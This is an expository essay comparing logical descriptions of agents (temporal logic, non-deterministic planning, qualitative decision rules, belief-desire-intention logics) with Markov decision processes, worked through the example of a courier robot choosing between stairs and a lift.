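# Logic and Markov decision processes as descriptions of how an agent decides

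## Two ways to describe an agent that decides

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions and so affects what happens next. Researchers have long described an agent's situation in two ways. A logical description consists of sentences that state what is true at the start, what each action can bring about, and what the agent should achieve. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists mostly of numbers. It gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and usually a reward for reaching that state. MDPs go back to Richard Bellman's work in 1957 and developed within operations research. The logical tradition comes from AI planning and from checking computer programs, for which Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977.

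Both descriptions often fit the same situation. This raises the questions of whether an agent needs less information to decide under one than under the other, and whether either description could replace the other. A very small example shows why these questions cannot be answered with a simple yes or no.

### A courier in a hall

A courier robot has to get from a hall to an office. It can take the stairs, where it may fall and break, or the lift, which often fails to leave the floor but does no damage. Each attempt takes one time step.

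| Action in the hall | Ends in the office | Stays in the hall | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The courier receives a reward of 1 for entering the office and no other reward. Once it reaches the office or breaks, it stays in that state. A single attempt is more likely to succeed by the stairs, but the courier can try the lift any number of times, so the better choice depends on how much a delay matters.

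### The courier as a Markov decision process

An MDP has a set of states (hall, office and broken in this example), a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition. It usually also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" refers to an assumption about the states. Once the present state is fixed, the past makes no difference to the odds of what comes next:

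$$\Pr(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, \dots, S_0) = \Pr(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a long survey of MDPs for planning researchers, point out that the Markov property is a property of the model, not of the system. Suppose the lift were less likely to work after a failed attempt. Then "hall" would no longer be enough to predict the next state, but the modeller could restore the Markov property by splitting it into "hall, lift not yet tried" and "hall, lift has failed", which makes the model larger. The same method works whenever the future depends on only a fixed number of past steps.

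A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state or after every history. A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the present state. "Always take the lift" is memoryless, but "try the lift once, then take the stairs" is not, because the courier acts differently the second time despite standing in the same hall.

The states, actions, probabilities and rewards describe the building, what it does to couriers, and which outcomes bring reward, but they don't describe the courier itself. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that their whole field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no standard model of an agent. In an MDP the agent appears only as a policy, with no account of how the agent arrived at that policy. Some logical descriptions include the agent's beliefs and aims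 in the model, so the two traditions do not always describe the same thing.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole future. The usual choice is the discounted return, in which a reward loses a factor γ for every step of delay:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Here R₀ is the reward for the first transition. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state on. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

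$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

In this equation, the value of a state is the average immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The equation replaces an infinite future with a single step and the values of the states one step away.

For the courier, the office and the broken state are worth 0, since nothing further pays there. The stairs are therefore worth 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9, whatever γ is, because everything happens on the first step. Under the policy "always take the lift", the hall has a value V that appears on both sides:

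V = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · γV, and so V = 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ).

With γ = 0.8 this comes to about 0.83, and the courier should take the stairs. With γ = 0.95 it comes to about 0.95, and the lift is better. The two are equal when 0.5 = 0.9 − 0.45γ, which gives γ = 8/9, so the lift is the right choice only when γ is above that. A discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and picks one definite action in each state. The courier has only two actions in the hall, so no other policy can do better than the better of these two.

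For larger models, people solve the equation with an algorithm instead of by hand. The simplest, value iteration, starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. With γ = 0.95 and a first guess of 0 everywhere, the hall's value is 0.9 after the first pass, when the stairs give the maximum. From the second pass on, the lift gives the maximum, and the value rises to 0.9275, then about 0.941, approaching 0.952. The value after n passes is the best the courier can do with n moves left, so it should take the stairs with one move left and start with the lift with two or more. Boutilier and colleagues give a similar case, an office robot that can fetch mail, which it always delivers, or coffee, which earns a larger reward but which it hands over successfully only 30% of the time. Starting empty-handed, the robot should fetch mail with two steps left but coffee with three, because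 the extra step gives it a second try at handing the coffee over.

If the courier cannot tell which state it is in, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the policy has to be based on observations instead of states.

### What the discount factor is doing

The choice between stairs and lift depends on γ, which is uncomfortable because nothing in the story of the courier fixed its value. Boutilier and colleagues list the usual justifications for discounting. One is economic, since money that comes sooner can earn interest. Another is that the process may stop. If the courier's battery dies with probability 1 − γ after each step, then 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ) is the probability that a courier using the lift arrives before its battery dies. The threshold of 8/9 then means that the lift is worth it if the risk of the battery dying is below one in nine per step. But discounting also has a mathematical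 use, which is to keep the sum finite when rewards go on for ever, and Boutilier and colleagues warn that one should check whether it is appropriate. If discounting is there only to keep the sum finite, the courier's choice depends on a number that describes nothing about its situation.

One solution is to look for a policy that stays optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, called a Blackwell optimal policy after the statistician David Blackwell. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies the Blackwell threshold, the smallest number such that, for any discount factor above it, every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. For the courier, the threshold is 8/9 and the Blackwell optimal policy is the lift. The threshold can be much closer to 1 in other models. Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier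 constructions with n states in which 1/(1 − threshold) grows like 2 to the power n/3, whereas for the courier this quantity is 9. So a discount factor that looks farsighted, such as 0.99, may still be below the threshold in a model of moderate size.

Authors use different conventions, but most of the differences do not matter here. Allamigeon and colleagues also discount the first reward, which multiplies every value by γ and does not change the threshold. Others attach rewards to states. If the courier received a reward of 1 for every step spent in the office, both of the courier's values would be multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and the comparison between them would not change.

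### The courier in logic

A planner in the logical tradition would start from facts that can be true or false: *hall*, *office*, *broken*. At the start *hall* is true and the other two are false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, the facts it changes. That is how *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) sets out a planning problem, with a car as the example: any move between two places either leaves the tyres intact or causes a flat. For the courier:

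- Stairs. Precondition: *hall*. Possible results: *office* becomes true and *hall* false, or *broken* becomes true and *hall* false.
- Lift. Precondition: *hall*. Possible results: *office* becomes true and *hall* false, or nothing changes.

This kind of planning lists what may happen without assigning probabilities. *AI Planning* (2024), a survey of the field, treats it as a variant of probabilistic planning in which the probabilities are unknown or not given.

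What remains is the goal. It could be a plain fact, *office*, but many goals concern the whole course of events: never break, get there before noon, keep coming back. Linear temporal logic (LTL) covers goals like these. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, meaning an infinite sequence of states, each with the facts that hold in it. Formulas start from single facts and grow by the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) and by temporal operators. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the meaning rule by rule. For a run w:

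- a single fact is true of w if it holds in the first state of w;
- X φ ("next φ") is true of w if φ is true of w with its first state removed;
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true of w if ψ is true from some point on the run, and φ is true from every point before that one;
- F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ", and G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ.

Many authors write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. The rules can express a surprisingly wide range of tasks. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives short formulas for standard exercises from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from trial and error. Balancing a pole is "always not dropped". Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G *up*, or "eventually, always up". A taxi job is F(*picked up* ∧ F *delivered*).

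A formula by itself does not rank the stairs and the lift, because either may go well or badly. If the probabilities are available, there is an obvious ranking. Fix a policy; the MDP then gives a probability to every set of runs that a formula can pick out, and the satisfaction probability of the formula is the probability that the run makes it true. Three short formulas, with the courier starting in the hall, give these:

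| Formula | In words | Always stairs | Always lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| X *office* | in the office after one move | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| F *office* | in the office sooner or later | 0.9 | 1 |
| G ¬*broken* | never broken | 0.9 | 1 |

The probability of "eventually office" is 1 because the courier is still in the hall after k rides with probability 0.5 to the power k, which shrinks to 0 as k grows. F *office* is false on the run where the lift fails forever, but that run has probability 0. Having probability 1 is therefore weaker than being true on every possible run. Without probabilities, one needs some other way to decide how to treat the endless run.

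The 1 also follows from an equation. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses the undiscounted version of the Bellman equation, in which a goal state has value 1 and any other state has the value of its best action, averaged over the next states. For the lift, the equation is V = 0.5 + 0.5V, so V = 1. For the broken courier, it is V = V, which any number solves, so the algorithm has to handle such dead ends and loops separately. Discounting has a technical advantage here, because the courier's equation would then be V = γV, which only 0 solves.

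Palasamudram and colleagues also point out that a run that first reaches its target at step k counts as γ to the power k under discounting, and as 1 under "eventually". Early and late arrivals satisfy the formula F *office* equally, so the lift is the better choice under it, without any threshold. The courier's owner may want a fast delivery, though, and can then write a deadline into the formula or use the variant of LTL that Littman and colleagues propose, in which "eventually" expires at a random step, much as the battery did above.

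A goal with a deadline can require a policy with memory. Take X X *office*, "in the office after two moves". Trying the lift twice succeeds with probability 0.75, and taking the stairs succeeds with probability 0.9. It is better to try the lift once and then, if still in the hall, take the stairs. This policy succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.95, but the courier has to keep track of how much of the formula is still outstanding, which the state "hall" does not contain. Yang and colleagues note that the best policy for an LTL goal in general needs such memory, while discounted rewards never require it.

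### What a modeller has to supply

The general model described by Boutilier and colleagues needs six inputs to produce a decision: states, actions with their transition probabilities, observations, a value for each history, a horizon (how many steps count) and a criterion for what makes a policy good enough. If the agent always sees the state, the observations are not needed.

| | MDP with rewards | MDP with an LTL goal | Facts and an LTL goal, no probabilities |
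|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | states | states, with the facts true in each | facts; the states follow from them |
| Start | not needed for a policy that covers every state | a start state | the facts true at the start |
| Actions | which are available | which are available | preconditions |
| Results | probability of each next state | probability of each next state | list of possible results |
| Aim | a reward for each transition | a formula | a formula |
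| Time | discount factor or horizon | only what the formula contains | only what the formula contains |
| Rule for choosing | highest expected return | highest satisfaction probability | a rule for plans that may or may not succeed |

The rule in the last row is also an input, though "maximise the expected return" is so customary that this is easy to forget. An agent that wanted a good worst case would need a different rule. The right-hand column has no customary rule, and the agent's decisions depend heavily on which one is chosen.

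A description of a decision is minimal if its inputs settle the decision but no longer do so when any one of them is missing. By this test, all the main inputs of the rewarded MDP are needed. Without γ, either the stairs or the lift could be the right choice. The same is true without the probabilities. If the stairs succeeded 99% of the time, the threshold would move from 8/9 to 98/99, and a courier with γ = 0.95 would switch from the lift to the stairs. The rewards are needed too, because a penalty of 10 for breaking lowers the value of the stairs to −0.1 and makes the lift the right choice for every γ.

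An agent can choose the lift without knowing the exact figures. It is enough to know that γ is above 8/9, and the probabilities could also change a good deal before the decision changed. A full MDP determines the value of every policy, which is more than is needed to pick the best one.

With the goal F *office* and the satisfaction probability as the measure, γ and the rewards are no longer needed, and for this courier neither is most of the information in the probabilities. If the courier keeps trying, any lift that works with some fixed chance above 0, and otherwise leaves it in the hall, gets it to the office with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues cite the general fact behind this: the states from which an agent can reach its goal with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely each one is. But when no action can reach the goal with probability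 1, the choice depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose the lift can also jam for good with the courier inside, and each try has probability 0.5 of reaching the office, 0.4 of leaving the courier in the hall and 0.1 of jamming. The lift then gets the courier to the office with probability 0.5/0.6, about 0.83, and the stairs are better, though not certain either.

The minimal description of an agent therefore depends on the decision and the aim. The handbook chapter *Reasoning about Action and Change* (2020) makes a milder version of this point: the choice of a model depends on the available information and the model's intended use.

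A description with few items can still take a lot of space to write down. The office robot of Boutilier and colleagues has a location (five values), a degree of tidiness in the lab (five values) and four facts about mail and coffee that are true or false. That makes 5 · 5 · 16 = 400 states, and a complete transition table for a single action has 160,000 entries, most of them 0. *A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action* (2013) calls the work of filling in such a table "daunting". A description by facts avoids the table, since it lists only what each action changes. A modeller can also attach probabilities to the effects of actions described this way, so much of the apparent economy of logic over MDPs comes from describing states by facts instead of listing them.

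### Four separate questions

People who compare logic and Markov decision processes can easily misunderstand each other, because "better" may refer to what a modeller can express, what an algorithm can compute, what a learner can find out, or what anyone can prove.

The first is about expressive power, or whether an aim stated in one form can also be stated in the other. Boutilier and colleagues mention wanting the workplace tidy as soon as possible after nine tomorrow morning. Rewards on states can express this aim only if the state includes the clock time.

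MDPs seem easier to solve than classical planning problems largely because the standard results measure the size of the input differently. An algorithm can solve a fully observable MDP in time polynomial in the number of states. Classical planning, which involves no chance, is PSPACE-complete in the number of facts, which in practice means that the worst cases take exponential time. But n facts can make up to 2^n states, so the same situation can be a much shorter input when it is described by facts than when its states are listed.

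An agent often lacks the table of probabilities and has to learn from experience. A courier new to the building, for example, would have to try the stairs to find out how dangerous they are. Whether such learning can be guaranteed to work depends on the goal. Yang and colleagues prove that for goals like F *office*, no finite number of trials, fixed without prior knowledge of the building, can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, although such guarantees exist for discounted rewards.

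Logic is well suited to proof. The lists of possible results are enough to prove that a courier that only uses the lift never breaks, whatever the odds and however long it keeps trying. An agent can also use such proofs to choose, acting on what it can derive about its own actions.

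## Choosing actions without probabilities

A courier that knows only the possible outcomes of each action can still tell safer plans from riskier ones. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) sorts plans by how strongly they guarantee reaching the goal. A plan here is the same as a policy.

- A weak plan reaches the goal on at least one possible run.
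- A strong plan reaches the goal on every possible run.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat itself, but wherever it leads, the agent can still reach the goal by continuing to follow it.

Taking the stairs is only a weak plan for reaching the office, because the courier may break on them. No strong plan exists, because the lift may also fail and leave the courier in the hall with the same two options, so every policy has some run on which the courier never arrives. Always taking the lift is a strong cyclic plan, because it leads only to the hall or the office, and from the hall the next ride may succeed.

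A planner can find such a plan by elimination. It starts by allowing every action in every state, then removes any action that might lead to a state from which it can't reach the goal. Removing an action can leave other states with no route to the goal, so the planner repeats the check until nothing changes. For the courier, no action leads from *broken* to *office*, so the planner removes the stairs and keeps the lift.

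The lift gets the courier to the office only if it does not fail for ever. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, criticise earlier definitions of strong cyclic plans for leaving this assumption implicit. They state it as the condition that, if the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often during a run, each possible result follows infinitely often. They prove that strong cyclic plans are exactly the plans that reach the goal on every run that meets this condition.

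One could instead assume that chance picks the result, with unknown odds that are never zero. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, show that the same plans work under both assumptions when the goal is to reach some state, but not for temporal goals in general. Their counterexamples use three places in a row. The agent can move only to the middle from either end, and from the middle it may land at either end. Suppose the goal is to be at the left end, and at the left end again two steps later. A run that repeats left, middle, right, middle forever uses both exits from the middle infinitely often but never meets the goal. If chance picks the exit, the agent meets the goal with probability 1. Aminof and colleagues also found published planning algorithms that were stated for the condition on runs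 but were correct only when chance picks the result.

### What a list of results leaves out

Suppose someone repairs the stairs, and the chance of breaking falls from 0.1 to one in a million. The logical description stays the same because breaking is still possible, so the lift is still the only strong cyclic plan. In an MDP with γ = 0.9, however, the repair changes the best choice from the lift to the stairs. The lift is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.909, while the value of the stairs rises from 0.9 to 0.999999.

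The missing probabilities explain only part of this. A courier that knew all the odds and maximised the probability of "eventually office" would still take the lift, because the lift's probability is 1 and that of the repaired stairs is 0.999999. It would choose the stairs only if the description also penalised delay. A strong cyclic plan can be extremely slow. If the lift worked once in a million rides, taking it would still be the only strong cyclic plan, although the courier would need a million rides on average and the plan's value would be about 0.00001 at γ = 0.9.

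If the lift can also jam permanently, neither action belongs to a strong cyclic plan. Both are weak plans, and the list of results gives no reason to prefer either, whether the stairs fail one time in ten or nine times in ten.

### Worst cases

Researchers in qualitative decision theory look for rules that use more than a list of results but less than a full set of probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is). The oldest rules look at worst cases. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2022), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, a paper first published in 2000, study an agent that chooses once, knows which worlds are possible, and attaches a value to each action in each world. Suppose the courier does not know whether the stairs are dry or wet:

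| | Stairs dry | Stairs wet |
|---|---|---|
| Take the stairs | 10 | 1 |
| Take the lift | 4 | 4 |

Maximin picks the action whose worst value is highest. The lift's worst value is 4 and the stairs' is 1, so maximin picks the lift. Minmax regret compares each action with the best action in the same world and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The lift can fall short by 6 and the stairs by only 3, so this rule picks the stairs. The competitive ratio, which computer scientists use to judge algorithms that must act before they have received all their input, divides the best action's value by the chosen action's value instead of subtracting. The best action can be worth 2.5 times as much as the lift and 4 times as much as the stairs, so this rule picks the lift.

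The rules can disagree when given the same table. But Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if one rule can produce a pattern of choices, the other two can produce it from a different table of values, so an observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell which rule it follows.

They also characterise these patterns by two conditions. One is closure under unions: if the agent prefers an action when it knows only that the world is in set U, and also when it knows only that the world is in set W, it prefers that action when it knows only that the world is in U or W. Their example is Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. Alex will eat an unmarked bar known to be either Swiss or German, and the same holds with any other country in place of Germany. By closure under unions, Alex must then also eat a bar that may be Swiss, German, French, American, Canadian or Israeli. "Swiss" is one of two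 possibilities in each pair and one of six in the combined list, but the rule does not depend on how likely it is. For Alex, missing a Swiss bar is the worst case, and it remains so however many other countries are added.

The other condition, closure under chains, makes dislikes transitive. Roughly, if an agent dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow, it must dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow.

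An agent that meets both conditions has a short description. With 20 possible worlds, a full policy lists an action for each of the more than one million sets of worlds the agent might have to choose under. If there are two actions, a table of 40 values produces the same choices.

### Rankings and degrees of possibility

Worst-case rules treat an unlikely danger like a likely one. A natural fix is to rank worlds by plausibility and consider only the most plausible. *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Boutilier, 1994) introduces a logic for stating what an agent prefers and what is normally true, and goals can be derived directly from these statements. If the courier's description included "the stairs are normally safe", the courier could take them.

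This partly distinguishes a risk of 0.1 from a risk of one in a million, but it counts each danger either in full or not at all. It also does not account for small dangers adding up. A courier that climbs the repaired stairs a million times has about a 63% chance of breaking at least once. But a ranking gives "breaks on at least one trip" the same rank as "breaks on this trip", so the danger still counts as implausible.

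Brafman and Tennenholtz show that adding such a ranking to maximin allows no new patterns of choice if values can depend on the world as well as the action. Plain maximin makes the same choices once every value in the less plausible worlds is raised enough that the worst case never occurs in those worlds. The ranking does add something when values belong to outcomes alone, because an outcome such as "broken" must then have the same value in every world.

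Possibility theory grades uncertainty more finely, still without adding or multiplying. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, give axioms for a family of rules that take a kind of median where expected utility takes an average. The cautious rule in this family scores an action a as

$$\min_{s}\, \max\bigl(n(\pi(s)),\ u(a,s)\bigr)$$

where π(s) is the degree to which result s is possible, u(a, s) is its value, and n turns the scale upside down. A result lowers the score only if it is both bad and fairly possible.

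Suppose values and possibilities are both measured on a scale from 0 to 4, on which only the order matters. Reaching the office has value 4, staying in the hall 2 and breaking 0. The possibility of breaking on the stairs is 1, and every other result has possibility 4. Breaking contributes max(4 − 1, 0) = 3, so the stairs score 3. Staying in the hall contributes max(4 − 4, 2) = 2, so the lift scores 2 and the courier takes the stairs. If the possibility of breaking rises to 3, the stairs score 1 and the courier takes the lift.

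### How little a purely ordinal rule can do

The calculation above compared a 3 that came from "breaking is hardly possible" with a 2 that came from "staying in the hall is mediocre". That requires a common scale for uncertainty and value, which is a strong assumption for a theory meant to do without numbers. Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003) drop this assumption in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*. They require the preference between two actions to depend only on which does better in each world, not on how much better it does.

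They prove that this leaves a single form of rule: collect the worlds where the first action does better, collect the worlds where the second does better, and choose the action whose set is more likely. With ordinary probabilities, the rule can go in circles. Add a ramp to the courier's options, and take three equally likely worlds:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | stairs | lift | ramp |
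| World 2 | lift | ramp | stairs |
| World 3 | ramp | stairs | lift |

The stairs beat the lift in two worlds out of three, the lift beats the ramp in two, and the ramp beats the stairs in two, so the preferences form a cycle. Majority voting has the same problem. A companion paper, *Qualitative decision theory*, concludes that the ordinal approach is inconsistent with a probabilistic account of uncertainty.

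Dubois, Fargier and Perny find that strict preference stays transitive only under the kind of uncertainty found in non-monotonic logic, where an agent reasons from what is normally true. If unanimity and anonymity are also required, the uncertainty must be the kind described by possibility theory, where a set of worlds is only as plausible as its most plausible member.

This is very restrictive. If dry stairs are more plausible than wet ones, the courier must take the stairs, whether wet stairs would delay it by a minute or destroy it. If dry and wet are equally plausible, the rule gives no strict preference. An ordinal rule that avoids circles can't weigh a small chance of a large loss against a large chance of a small gain, the trade-off that makes the courier's decision hard.

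### The argument over numbers

The best reason to leave probabilities out is that nobody may know them. Aminof and colleagues mention odds that are unavailable, drift over time or are hard to estimate. A small error can change which action is best. At γ = 0.9 the courier should take the stairs if the chance of breaking is below 1/11, about 0.091. Ten breakages in a hundred trips give an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, which is too imprecise to show whether the true chance is below that threshold. The strong cyclic plan reaches the office with probability 1 under any fixed odds that leave the lift some chance of working. It is also easy to explain, since the stairs may break the courier and a broken courier can't get to the office. The MDP's reason for choosing the lift is that its value is 0.909 and that of the stairs is 0.9. Brafman and Tennenholtz add that researchers hope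 qualitative descriptions will be easier to obtain from experts and will allow faster algorithms.

Decision theorists reply that an agent with coherent preferences already has probabilities and utilities, even if no one has written them down. *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty* (Poole, 1997) relies on such arguments when it leaves all uncertainty to probabilities and uses logic only for the consequences of choices. The reply rests on theorems, the best known of which is Leonard Savage's. *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy's paper about adding intentions to decision theory, gives a version that goes back to Anscombe and Aumann. The agent compares lotteries whose outcomes may depend both on known odds and on facts it is unsure of. If its preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, there are probabilities and utilities such that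 it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Utilities and probabilities can be derived from an agent's preferences in steps. Suppose an immediate delivery has utility 1 and a broken courier has utility 0. The courier's owner can leave the courier in the hall with its lift or take a gamble that delivers at once with probability q and otherwise breaks the courier. The utility of the hall is the value of q at which the owner has no preference, which is 10/11 for an owner with γ = 0.9. Probabilities can be inferred from bets in a similar way. If this owner refuses to use stairs of unknown quality, the owner is in effect judging that they break couriers more than one time in eleven.

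The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it stored or calculated such numbers. It also depends on its axioms, and critics have focused on completeness and independence.

Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, doubts that this holds even for a restaurant meal, where a moderate menu and wine list allow over 400,000 combinations. His harder case is a factory schedule that must meet delivery dates, shorten work in progress, keep machines busy and avoid disruption. Sales and production managers weigh these aims differently, and Thomason sees no clear way to build one coherent utility function from them, nor an easy way to assign probabilities to so many interacting variables. The theorems also require the agent to rank an uncountable space of lotteries, as Roy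 points out, and Brafman and Tennenholtz object that most acts in Savage's theory are fictitious. One such act would deliver the parcel if the stairs are wet and break the courier if they are dry.

A decision theorist can answer that the factory has to run some schedule, so it makes the trade-off anyway. But choosing one schedule does not show that the managers ranked it above the others. Making one of two schedules a minute shorter would decide between them if the managers had found them exactly equal, but usually not if the managers could not rank them.

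Under independence, a part that two options share should not affect the choice between them. If A is at least as good as B, a coin toss between A and C must be at least as good as a coin toss between B and C. Maximin violates this. In an example from Brafman and Tennenholtz, one act is worth 2 in the first world and another is worth 1, while both are worth 3 in the second. An agent using maximin prefers the first act. If both acts are instead worth 1 in the second world, the agent is indifferent, although only the shared part has changed.

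This example supports independence, since the first act is never worse and sometimes better, and an indifferent agent may pass up a gain at no risk. Maximin can be changed to avoid this by comparing the next-worst results whenever the worst ones tie. With finitely many worlds and levels of value, however, the changed rule makes the same choices as maximising expected utility with all worlds equally likely and a far greater penalty for each lower level of value than for the one above it.

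Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is more awkward for defenders of independence. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two choices differ only in whether yellow also wins. The first implies that black has a probability below 1/3 and the second that it has a probability above 1/3, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Defenders of independence have to call this common pattern a mistake, while critics can call it reasonable caution about unknown odds.

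Brafman and Tennenholtz mention an intermediate approach by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which combines maximin with expected utility. The agent keeps its utilities but uses a set of probability distributions, and picks the action whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest. Suppose the courier knows only that the stairs break it with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. To choose, it needs just the upper bound of that range. At γ = 0.9 the stairs are worth at least 0.8 and the lift is worth 0.909, so it takes the lift. If an inspection lowers the range to between 0.001 and 0.05, the stairs are worth at least 0.95, so it takes them.

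## Intentions and policies compared

So far the courier has compared its options from scratch at every choice. A person with the same job would more likely decide once to take the lift and then stop thinking about the stairs. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of practical reasoning around this habit, and computer scientists based the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent on his theory. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, desires about how the world should be, and intentions, which are the desires it has committed to pursuing.

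Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, summarise Bratman's case for treating an intention as more than a mixture of beliefs and desires. A desire may influence what someone does, but an intention controls it. An intention also resists reconsideration and narrows later choices, so someone who intends to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow has no reason to look up trains. An intention can start out vague, as when someone decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring and picks the dates and the hotel later. According to Bratman, people give up an intention only when they have achieved it, believe they can't achieve it, or abandon a larger aim that it served.

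BDI is a theory for agents that can't work out a whole policy. Committing to a decision helps these agents because thinking takes time. An agent that already had an optimal policy would gain nothing by sticking to an earlier decision, since the policy gives the best action in every state.

### Logics of intention

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in a logic that has the temporal operators of LTL and adds operators for belief, preference and action. Meyer and colleagues give a simplified version in three steps:

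- An agent has the *achievement goal* φ if it prefers that φ eventually become true and believes that φ is false now.
- It has the *persistent goal* φ if it has the achievement goal φ and will keep it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
- It *intends* φ if it has the persistent goal φ and believes that an action of its own will eventually bring φ about.

An agent can intend something without intending the consequences it foresees. Someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt does not therefore intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque's original version also lets an agent drop a goal for other reasons. For example, a student who has forgotten the key to the dormitory may plan to climb the wall, then drop the plan once another student opens the door.

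Meyer and colleagues find it surprising that this definition reduces intention to belief, preference, time and action, since Bratman had argued against doing so. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead treated belief, desire and intention as three separate basic notions. In their logic, a possible world is a tree of futures. The agent considers several trees because it doesn't know which world it is in, and the branches within each tree represent what it could do there. Desires remove some of the branches, and intentions remove more.

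Rao and Georgeff use this logic to distinguish agents by when they drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, so such a courier would keep pressing the button of a lift that had closed for good. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it stops believing that success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops one when it stops wanting the result.

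Branching time also solves a puzzle about Little Nell, a girl in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her, is confident of succeeding, concludes that she will be safe, and so drops the intention. This reasoning is hard to block when time is modeled as a single line. When time is modeled as a tree, Nell is safe on only some branches, so believing that a rescue is possible is no reason to abandon the attempt.

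The 1991 paper *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013) adds probabilities and payoffs to the logic and shows how to convert a decision tree into possible worlds. The conversion makes one copy of the tree for each outcome of a chance event, removes the event from the copies, and repeats this until only the agent's choices remain. If the courier had a single move, the result would be four worlds, because the stairs may hold or give way and the lift may work or fail. If these two events are independent, the worlds have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The agent then finds the plan with the highest expected payoff across the worlds and commits to it. The calculation is ordinary decision theory, and the logic adds an account of what the agent does with the answer.

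### A plan for one path and a policy for every state

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the cycle that a working BDI agent runs through. The agent senses its surroundings and revises its beliefs. It then generates desires from its beliefs and current intentions. It keeps a consistent set of desires that it believes it can achieve, and these become its intentions. Finally, it selects a plan for them and acts. In most BDI systems, the agent picks the plan from a library that a programmer wrote in advance rather than computing it.

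The agent must also decide how often to reconsider its intentions. A cautious agent reconsiders after every action and may spend most of its time thinking. A bold agent waits until it has finished its plan, so it may walk a long way towards an object that is no longer there.

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, compare the plans of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent with the policies of an MDP. They use "intention" for a state the agent has committed to reaching, and "i-plan" for a sequence of actions meant to get it there along one path. In their example, an agent in state 18 plans to pass through states 23 and 25 to state 79, but its second action may take it to state 28 instead of 25. The next action in the i-plan would then lead back to state 18, so the agent has to notice the deviation and make a new plan or choose a new intention.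 A policy already contains an action for state 28, but computing the policy requires finding an action for every state, including those the agent might never visit.

### From policies to plans

Simari and Parsons say that an i-plan *obeys* a policy if, in each state the agent expects to pass through, the plan and the policy give the same action. They prove three propositions about when a BDI agent's i-plans obey an optimal policy.

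In a world without chance where the agent always sees the state, the i-plans obey the policy if the agent always picks the intention with the highest reward, then the i-plan with the highest reward, and breaks ties in the same order as the policy. When actions have uncertain results, the agent must choose both its intention and its i-plan to maximise expected utility. When the agent can't see the state, the same result holds with probability distributions over states in place of states.

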